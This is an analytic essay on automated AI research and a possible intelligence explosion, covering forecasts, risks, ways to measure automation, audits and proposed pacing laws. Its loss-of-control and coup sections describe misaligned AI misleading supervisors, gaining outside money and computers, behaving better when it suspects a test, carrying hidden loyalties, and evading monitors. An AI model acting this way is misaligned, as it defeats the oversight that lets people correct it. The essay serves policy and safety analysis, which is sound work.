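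A company can't rely on a model with a 16-hour horizon to do two days of work correctly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes when METR first tested it, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A research project may need even higher reliability because many of its steps depend on one another. At 80% reliability per step, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 11% of the time unless someone catches the errors.

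In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam, who doubts forecasts based on test scores, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as roughly flat. OpenAI published data after METR's report that showed only a small increase in OpenAI's rate of progress, which supports his reading. These data are hard to reconcile with a doubling at Anthropic unless the two companies use AI very differently, one has much stronger internal models, or their measures capture different things. An outside team with equal access to both companies could find out which explanation is right.

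Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. The team repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

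Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. This result is consistent with METR's. If AI is good at engineering and people supply the research judgement, the two together can work twice as fast, even if AI working alone produces papers that experts would reject. AI's judgement would also have to improve before a company could do without its researchers.

A doubling also doesn't show that AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up without more people or chips. In July, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough for that. METR's data can't settle the question because Anthropic's staff and computing power both grew throughout the period.

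### When might AI do all of it?

The fast forecasts mostly extend recent trends. The horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, and six more doublings would bring it to about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of a person's work. If it doubles every four months, as it has recently, AI would reach that level in March 2028, close to Chan and colleagues' tentative date of mid-2028 for months-long research projects. At the older pace of a doubling every seven months, AI would reach it in September 2029. In either case, AI would complete such projects only half the time.

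METR's earlier *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* predicted that AI would match researchers on challenging months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has since extrapolated from Anthropic's automation index. In a passage that Zvi quotes, he expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast depends on a very short data series, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

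Cotra's extrapolation predicts even faster progress. She finds that a naive projection gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with each gain in speed bringing the next one sooner. She does not present this as certain. METR's main measure covers only a year of faster progress, too little to show whether the pace is still rising or has settled at a higher level.

The slowest forecasts in the table come from a Forecasting Research Institute survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

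| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd | Nearly full automation of that research | End of 2027, plausibly |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Chan and colleagues | AI can do months-long research projects | Mid-2028, tentatively |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2047 (median) |
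| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | 2050 (median) |

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differing definitions. Under the institute's definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law and medicine. An AI that had replaced every researcher at Anthropic could still fail that test. The last two medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. Clark's odds are for another event, a model building its successor with no human involvement.

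The trend itself may also slow down. Part of the recent growth in time horizons came from companies rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning from a small base. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of the budget and can no longer grow much faster than the total. Even so, its median forecast for AGI was only three years away. Ord also expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

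So far this year, several forecasters have instead underestimated progress. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its survey of AGI dates ran in April and May, months before METR's findings.

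## What would an explosion put at risk?

An intelligence explosion would bring forward the benefits of advanced AI along with its dangers. Chan and colleagues expect that medical cures, and perhaps technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing, could arrive years or decades earlier than at the present pace. Slowing an explosion would delay these benefits, which is a reason against doing it.

### Benefits that would arrive sooner

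In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They hope for much longer healthy lives and enough material wealth for everyone to live better than today's billionaires.

They estimate that this would take a roughly 600-fold rise in research effort over ten years. The number of human researchers grows by only about 4% a year. In their conservative scenario, which has no software feedback loop, AI research effort matches human effort and then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

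That would be far more than enough if science needed only more thinking, but some experiments, such as drug trials in people, can't be hurried. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, that simulations can replace some tests, and that AI could plan the remaining ones much better. This reply is good for progress as a whole but weaker for medicine. In a footnote, they also try a more pessimistic model, in which extra researchers soon have little to do but wait for experiments to finish. In that model, ten million times the research effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

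AI has already sped up parts of biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one year. Its predictions leave out some details that determine how a drug works, so chemists still need laboratory experiments. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude had designed protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target. The article also notes that restricting public biological data as a precaution against misuse could slow science.

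Slowing an explosion would mostly delay such benefits rather than cancel them, but some people would die waiting for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, and that a slowdown delayed them by two years. Two million people would die who could have been saved. If the slowdown also lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save, on average, about eight million of the people alive today. The comparison therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether a slowdown would help prevent it.

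### Threats could outrun defences

Chan and colleagues fear that AI would create new threats faster than society could adapt to them. Their clearest example is a biological attack. For such an attack to succeed, AI would have to make a dangerous virus easier to design, and someone who wanted to cause harm would have to get access to that AI and produce the virus. The virus would then have to spread before anyone could stop it.

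AI could favour the attacker even if it sped up the design of viruses and vaccines equally. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that infections double every five days and that a vaccine takes 60 days to make and distribute after it is designed. A hundred infections would become about 400,000 in that time. Cutting the design work from 30 days to one would prevent nearly six earlier doublings. That would help a lot, but the 12 doublings during manufacture and distribution would still happen.

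Vaccine design can already be quick. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) says mRNA, the technology behind some Covid-19 vaccines, can generate new defences in days rather than years, though its author has a commercial stake in RNA medicine. Official procedures are slower. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice.

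AI can also help before a vaccine is ready. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects AI to flag unusual patterns of disease and improve environmental surveillance. In the example above, starting the response ten days earlier would cut infections by three-quarters. Nobody has established whether attackers or defenders would gain more overall. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (2026), Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini drew on five expert workshops and listed research questions rather than giving an answer.

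The step in this chain most likely to fail is turning a design into a working virus. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Richard Moulange, who works on biosecurity, describes scientists who used an AI model to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made a number of the viruses and found that many were viable. These scientists were experts with a laboratory, and an attacker would also need skill, equipment and time for failed experiments. Slow physical work would therefore delay weapons as well as cures, though an attacker does not have to prove that a product is safe.

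Defenders may keep pace with attackers better in computer security, because both sides work digitally. An AI system that finds a weakness in a program can also write and test a repair, and the developer can send it to millions of machines at almost no cost. But Chan and colleagues point out that human procedures could slow the defenders. A hospital might wait weeks to install a repair while it checks that its equipment will still work. Who gets the best AI systems first also matters, because defenders with a head start could repair weaknesses before attackers found them.

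AI may become superhuman at a few things, such as hacking or mathematics, long before it surpasses people at everything. Chan and colleagues think this would give society more time to respond. The extra time would help most against dangers that require many abilities at once, since a system that was superhuman only at hacking could still do serious harm.

Leaders would also have less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". AI advisers might help leaders understand events faster, but leaders would have to decide how far to trust the advice.

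### People could lose track of the research

Automated research could also lead to a loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems. Chan and colleagues' argument has roughly four steps:

1. As AI does more of the research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them.
2. One of the AI systems is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and nobody notices.
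3. That system passes the flaw on to the successors it helps to build, or gets past the barriers around it.
4. A more capable system then acts against human interests, and people can't stop it.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much work people would have to supervise. He imagines 10,000 AI agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second:

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^12 tokens a day

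A thousand researchers reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would average about 10^8 words a day. If a token is roughly a word, the agents would produce about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. Lermen then assumes that the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months. Starting from September 2026, the ratio would reach about a million in four years.

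The estimate depends heavily on how fast the agents write. Lermen takes the speed from a test of Nvidia's chips and assumes that the agents as a group never sit idle. Chan and colleagues put a researcher's working day at only half a million tokens. If each of the 10,000 agents wrote that much each day, together they would produce about 50 times what the thousand people could read. But a company could run many more than 10,000 agents, as Anthropic already does.

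People could oversee AI systems without reading all their output, just as the head of a large laboratory reads summaries and checks some of the details. Random checks are good at finding common faults but not rare ones. If people read a random ten-thousandth of the output, they would have about a 63% chance of seeing a fault that occurred 10,000 times, but only a one-in-10,000 chance of seeing one that occurred once, such as a single harmful change to the code that trains the next model.

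Other AI systems would therefore do most of the supervision. Google DeepMind has proposed a hierarchy in which monitors that need little computing power pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. Lermen objects that this requires a trustworthy AI overseer, which safety researchers do not yet know how to build. He also expects people to stop double-checking after the first few rounds of good results, as they do with other kinds of automation.

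Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but this record can be incomplete. Lermen reports that Claude Mythos Preview wrote about possibly being in a test in only about 1% of transcripts, while tools that examined its internal calculations found signs of such awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed those signals, the model misbehaved modestly more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

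The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can get past the barriers around them, though deliberately shaping a successor would take more planning. Flaws could also pass from one model to the next unintentionally. If a model that exaggerates its results helps write training data, the next model may learn to exaggerate too. This would make the research less reliable, but it is very different from an attempt to take control.

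The last step is the least certain, at least in its most extreme form. Lermen describes a scenario in which a misaligned system misleads its supervisors, then acquires money and computers outside the company. People could still cut the power to data centres, so his scenario also includes advanced robots that maintain the machines and protect their electricity supply. Those robots don't exist yet. However, being able to cut the power would offer little protection if people didn't realise anything was wrong, or if they depended on the system too much to switch it off.

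AI might also speed up the safety research that would prevent these harms. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems found better solutions than human experts to one safety problem. Lermen expects safety research to fall behind anyway, because an automated researcher can easily measure whether a model has become better at coding but not whether it has become more honest. The experiment doesn't refute him, because solutions to that problem could be scored numerically.

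MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that a failure to control AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. This shows how widespread the concern is, but nobody has a track record of predicting such events.

### A small lead could become decisive

AI could do great harm even if it always obeyed the people in charge of it. States, companies and branches of government can restrain one another partly because none of them can vastly outthink the rest. Chan and colleagues fear that an explosion would end this balance by turning a short lead in AI into an overwhelming one.

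MacAskill and Moorhouse show how this could happen with two economies that follow the same path, one of them slightly ahead. If both grow exponentially at a constant rate, the leader's economy stays the same multiple of the follower's. If growth keeps accelerating, the multiple rises. In their example the size of the economy at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead, so the ratio between them is

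e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

Although the follower stays only one unit of time behind, the leader's economy grows from about 20 times the size of the follower's at time 1 to about 150 times at time 2.

The gap between AI developers could widen in the same way. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' progress in the first four months after AI took over all AI research. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is modest at today's pace, but in Davidson's scenario the leader would make three years' progress before open models reached its starting point.

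A state with such a lead might turn a modest military advantage into a decisive one, and rivals might attack first to prevent this. But rivals might catch up by copying ideas or stealing a model. If progress faded because good ideas had run out, the leader would slow first and the others could close the gap. Davidson and colleagues think the number of frontier developers is more likely to shrink than grow, though they accept that it might grow, partly because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling.

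Their main concern is that one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. Anyone who attempts this today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. If AI systems replaced such officials and followed the president's orders even when they were illegal, this check would disappear. Autonomous weapons would be especially dangerous, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

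The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with AI could order it to make the next generation of models loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and the armed forces might eventually buy systems with a hidden allegiance. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, although Davidson and colleagues called these examples basic and easy to discover in 2025. Tests might improve as fast as deception does, unless the leading company's AI was much more capable than the auditors' AI.

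A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself. It would then have superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and few employees who could object or warn the public.

Such a group would find it hardest to turn its intellectual advantage into physical force. AI that was openly or secretly loyal to the group could take over a country by force only if the country's armed forces had come to rely on it, and they could reduce that risk by buying AI from several suppliers. A group that instead had exclusive access to advanced AI would have to build its own weapons or gain control of someone else's.

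Power could also shift without a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers governments that come to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic operations. The company might then gain great power over the state without planning to.

Anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust it. A reader commenting on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that misaligned systems could then easily take power for themselves, because the plotters would struggle to use other people to control the AI. Davidson and colleagues also think a coup might succeed only until the AI turned against the coup's leaders.

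Reducing one danger can make another worse. If rivals quickly obtain the leader's models, nobody can keep a decisive advantage, but more people can misuse the technology. A government could make theft harder by moving all frontier development into a single secure project, but its leaders would then have exclusive access to the most powerful AI in the country.

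## How could governments tell that one was starting?

Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so an intelligence explosion could begin without anyone outside the company knowing. If progress became ten times as fast, a company that held back each new model for three months would leave outsiders two and a half years behind, measured at today's pace.

Chan and colleagues urge governments to consider requiring standardised reports from the companies whose AI is best at AI research. Existing rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for this research or don't specify what companies must measure. The reports would help governments estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is, notice if one starts, and check whether people still oversee the research.

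### Which figures would help

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies could track. It recommends using them together, because any one of them can mislead on its own.

The most obvious thing to measure is the share of research that AI does. A company can estimate this by surveying staff or by using software to record how researchers spend their time. If they spend less time writing code and designing experiments, and more time instructing AI and checking its work, AI is probably doing more of the research. But surveys are subjective, and the software would not record thinking that researchers do away from their computers.

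Even an accurate estimate of the share of research done by AI is a poor guide to how fast research is progressing. AI might do 95% of the work while people's decisions about the direction of research slow down everything else. If AI then took over those decisions, its share would rise by at most five percentage points, but progress could become much faster. Staff numbers can also mislead, because a company might hire more researchers as AI made each one more productive. The number might not fall until automation was nearly complete.

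Companies can measure algorithmic gains by how much less compute they need to reach the same test score. This measure includes progress from any cause, so better data or human ideas could raise it. It also doesn't measure the highest score that models can achieve. The compute needed to reach 50% on a test could keep falling while no model ever scored above 75%.

Economists need to know how companies split spending between people, experiments and AI labour to estimate the returns to research effort, r. The split might also reveal automation, since a company that replaces researchers with AI spends a larger share of its budget on compute. But that share also rises if chips become more expensive or training runs get bigger, so a breakdown of compute by use would help. If the compute that runs a company's own AI researchers grows much faster than the compute that serves its customers, the company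 is probably automating research rather than just growing. It could hide this by recording the AI researchers' work under another heading.

AI's role in major decisions is a better sign of whether people are still in control. For each large training run or release, a company could record whether AI proposed the options, analysed them, or made a recommendation that managers adopted almost unchanged. It could also list what AI is allowed to do without human approval. Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. A rule that someone must approve every training run also offers little protection if that person approves everything.

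Companies could also count incidents in which AI sabotages an experiment or hides its misbehaviour, but a low count might only mean that they are missing incidents. To estimate how many it misses, a company can instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a copy of its research environment and see how often its monitors catch it. If they catch half of these staged attempts and the company records 20 real incidents in a quarter, the true number would be about 40, or more if real sabotage is harder to detect. Better monitors would raise the recorded number even if the AI's behaviour stayed the same, so the count alone would make more careful companies look worse.

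Most of these figures record automation that has already happened. Tests of AI's research ability can give earlier warning, but they mainly cover software engineering, and companies may omit poor results. It is also unclear which values should cause alarm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on AI's part in their research, but neither has proposed values at which it would limit automation.

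### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run but before its developer trains it for particular uses.

At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, averaged over text it has not seen before:

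log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

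OpenAI calculated its published scores on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The third column below shows them as average probabilities (geometric means), assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
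| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The measure could suit governments because a company can calculate it for a model that no outsider has used. If scores suddenly began improving faster, that would be a warning, though not proof that AI was responsible. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

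Perplexity also doesn't measure gains from later training. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, even though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and could reason far better. A government that watched only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

Companies' scores are hard to compare because each company uses its own data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they worsen the score. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that the scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Measuring the loss per character would largely solve the token problem, and an outside body could keep the test text secret so that companies couldn't train on it.

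No model can reach a score of zero, because every text is partly unpredictable, but nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* describes. He expects scores to improve more slowly near the minimum, while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. Slower improvement in scores could therefore reassure governments when ability was rising fastest.

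Pachocki also wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross them until they can monitor AI better. He did not propose a first limit or a date.

### What a quarterly report might show

Suppose two companies send a government quarterly reports for a year. Effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, grows at the same accelerating rate at both companies.

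| Growth in the quarter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, both companies | 32% | 40% | 52% | 70% |
| Company A: training compute | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Company A: software efficiency | 32% | 40% | 52% | 70% |
| Company B: training compute | 15% | 22% | 32% | 48% |
| Company B: software efficiency | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Someone who saw only the companies' models might not be able to tell the companies apart. Company B is adding chips faster each quarter while its software improves at a steady rate. If it stopped adding chips, its progress would fall back to 15% a quarter.

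Suppose Company A reports that its software is improving faster every quarter and that AI is doing a growing share of the work. Over the same period, it has not added researchers, training compute, compute for experiments or chips for running AI researchers. A self-feeding loop should produce this pattern.

The government still couldn't be sure an intelligence explosion was starting, because a major discovery by human researchers or a one-off gain from automating the easier tasks could also raise efficiency for several quarters. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. If people working alone fell further behind the other groups each quarter, AI would be the more likely cause of the rise in efficiency.

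Real reports will rarely be this clear, because companies usually add staff, chips and AI at the same time. The government would have to estimate how much progress the extra staff and chips should have produced, then subtract that from the total. Company B could also look like Company A if it measured efficiency in ever larger training runs, because some algorithms help more at larger scales. To avoid this, companies could measure efficiency at the same scale every quarter.

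### Reports, audits and resident inspectors

Company A could hide its loop by recording that the chips running its AI researchers were serving customers. Whether anyone noticed would depend on how the government checked.

Company reports to government are the cheapest method and can cover every frontier developer in the same format. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. But a feedback loop at one company might not show up in industry totals. Companies would also collect the figures themselves, and might understate their automation to avoid regulation.

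In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi worries that any developer could game the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. His example is Anthropic, which writes one safety framework to comply with Californian law and has a separate policy of its own.

An auditor can compare a report with the company's records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see how companies train models and allocate compute, and to interview staff. With that access, an auditor could check whether Company A's "customer" chips were really serving customers.

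Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors rely less on what a company tells them and examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Because an audit can become misleading within days, Brundage and colleagues also want automated monitoring and new reviews after major releases or incidents.

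Embedded evaluators are on site while the work happens, so they might hear about Company A's AI researchers before the next report was due. Chan and colleagues point to two US agencies as models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has examiners working inside the largest national banks. Karpf's objection applies to both comparisons, because these inspectors and examiners have legal powers, whereas the evaluators now at AI companies are there by invitation.

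A government could require reports from every frontier developer, send auditors when the figures look odd, and place resident staff at the few leading companies.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

Amodei promised in September that evaluators would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether Anthropic followed its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI made a similar promise.

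On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

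Only METR has this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October.

Much less is public about how OpenAI has carried out its promise. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. OpenAI has been more willing to share figures, and published its perplexity scores even though they give competitors a clearer idea of where it stands. After Amodei's second essay, Zvi wrote that it was good that the companies were letting evaluators in, but that they were not giving them the full access they had promised.

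*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls for a law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The timing matters for detecting an explosion because a check at public release might come after the model had already helped to build its successor.

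### Trade secrets and independence

The training methods that evaluators need to understand may be the ones rivals would most like to copy. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies and it fears leaks. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. But a better architecture is one of the main ways a self-feeding loop could make software more efficient, so withholding it could hide important evidence.

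Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to test their defences. They suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI could also summarise material that no outsider may see, but auditors would then have to trust an AI system's account of work that other AI systems may have done.

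Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, so reviewers may worry about losing access if they are too critical. Job offers, like the one Anthropic made to a METR assessor, also put pressure on reviewers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

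Independent evaluators may still be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people can't read everything a company produces, but if they had the records of how the company used its chips, they could check the few figures that would distinguish Company A from Company B.

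Published findings could also help rivals go faster. A description of a method that doubled training efficiency would help every competitor. Knowing only that someone had doubled it would help them less, though it would show them that a large gain was possible and might make them hurry.

Confidential reports would reduce this problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators could sometimes receive the full version of an audit while the public sees a redacted one, as it did with METR's November assessment. A regulator would need experts who could understand the audit and security good enough to protect it, because an agency holding every leading developer's secrets would be an obvious target for spies.

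## How could a government slow it down?

If a company's reports showed its software improving faster every quarter, with no extra chips or staff to explain it, a government would need legal powers to slow the research. Proposals range from safety conditions on the next training run to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is more detailed than anything OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI has proposed, according to Common Dreams. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. But he wants a law that would slow development down, based on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

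- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks when it starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using the model internally, as well as for public release. It also discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or a licensed private body tests the models and audits the company. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can block its release, internal use or training.
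- **Embedded evaluators.** Every company that the law covers must admit them.
- **A waiting period.** A company waits about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency can extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** If a model reaches a set level of ability and its safety and security don't meet the standard for that level, the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

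The first and third principles would give the government information, while the other three would let it slow a company down. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. US states could pass stricter rules, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

### Safety conditions

The mildest approach is to require a company to meet certain safety conditions before it starts a training run or uses a new model internally. The major developers already test their models before release. Zvi doubts that compulsory tests and audits would have "teeth", and they would change little unless a bad result could stop a company from training or using the model.

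A government could require AI companies to submit a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This puts the burden of proof on the company rather than the regulator. Regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil already require safety cases, and OpenAI has called for them before large training runs.

Before a training run, the company might use smaller models to predict what the new one will be able to do. It would then have to show either that a model with those abilities could not cause a catastrophe or that the company's defences would stop it from doing so. Staged escape attempts could provide some of the evidence. The prediction is the weakest part, because a large model may have abilities that smaller ones lack. The company could therefore pause at set points during the run to check the partly trained model against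 its predictions.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think that approving models case by case will fail, Common Dreams reports. They argue that nobody can yet reliably determine what dangers a model might pose, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. A strict regulator could refuse approval whenever the evidence was too weak, but if it nearly always is, this would amount to a pause.

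### Limits on gains per period

A company that met safety conditions quickly could still advance as fast as its research allowed. A government could instead limit how much models may improve in a given period. Pachocki's proposed limits, based partly on perplexity, could work this way.

A regulator could, for example, allow a company's log-perplexity to fall by no more than 0.02 a quarter (an invented figure). A company whose best model scored 0.76 would then need at least a year to reach 0.68. Developers can measure this score during training, so the company could stop a run when it reached the limit. However, if small improvements matter more as scores approach their minimum, as Pachocki expects, a constant limit would let ability grow faster and faster, so the regulator would have to keep tightening it.

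Under Amodei's fifth principle, models could improve as fast as safety and security kept up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A rule based on timing could hold back a company that had met every safety standard, which would be useful if the standards turned out to be wrong.

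OpenAI published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, they gave no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. A regulator would need at least a threshold to enforce such a commitment.

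### A wait between generations

Amodei's waiting period targets the feedback loop. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, which would give human researchers time to study the new model first.

Dividing a year by the length of the wait gives the largest number of generations in which each model can help to build the next:

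365 / 90 ≈ 4

365 / 60 ≈ 6

365 / 14 ≈ 26

The last figure is for the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself. All three figures leave out training time. The third column below adds three months of training after each wait. The fourth applies the wait to Chan and colleagues' worked example, in which software doubles in quality nine times in 17 months, with each doubling faster than the last. That column assumes each doubling needs one new model and takes at least as long as the wait.

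| Waiting period | Most generations a year, with instant training | Most generations a year, with three months' training | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 4 | 17 months |
| 14 days | 26 | 3.5 | 17 months |
| 60 days | 6 | 2.4 | 22 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 2 | 29 months |

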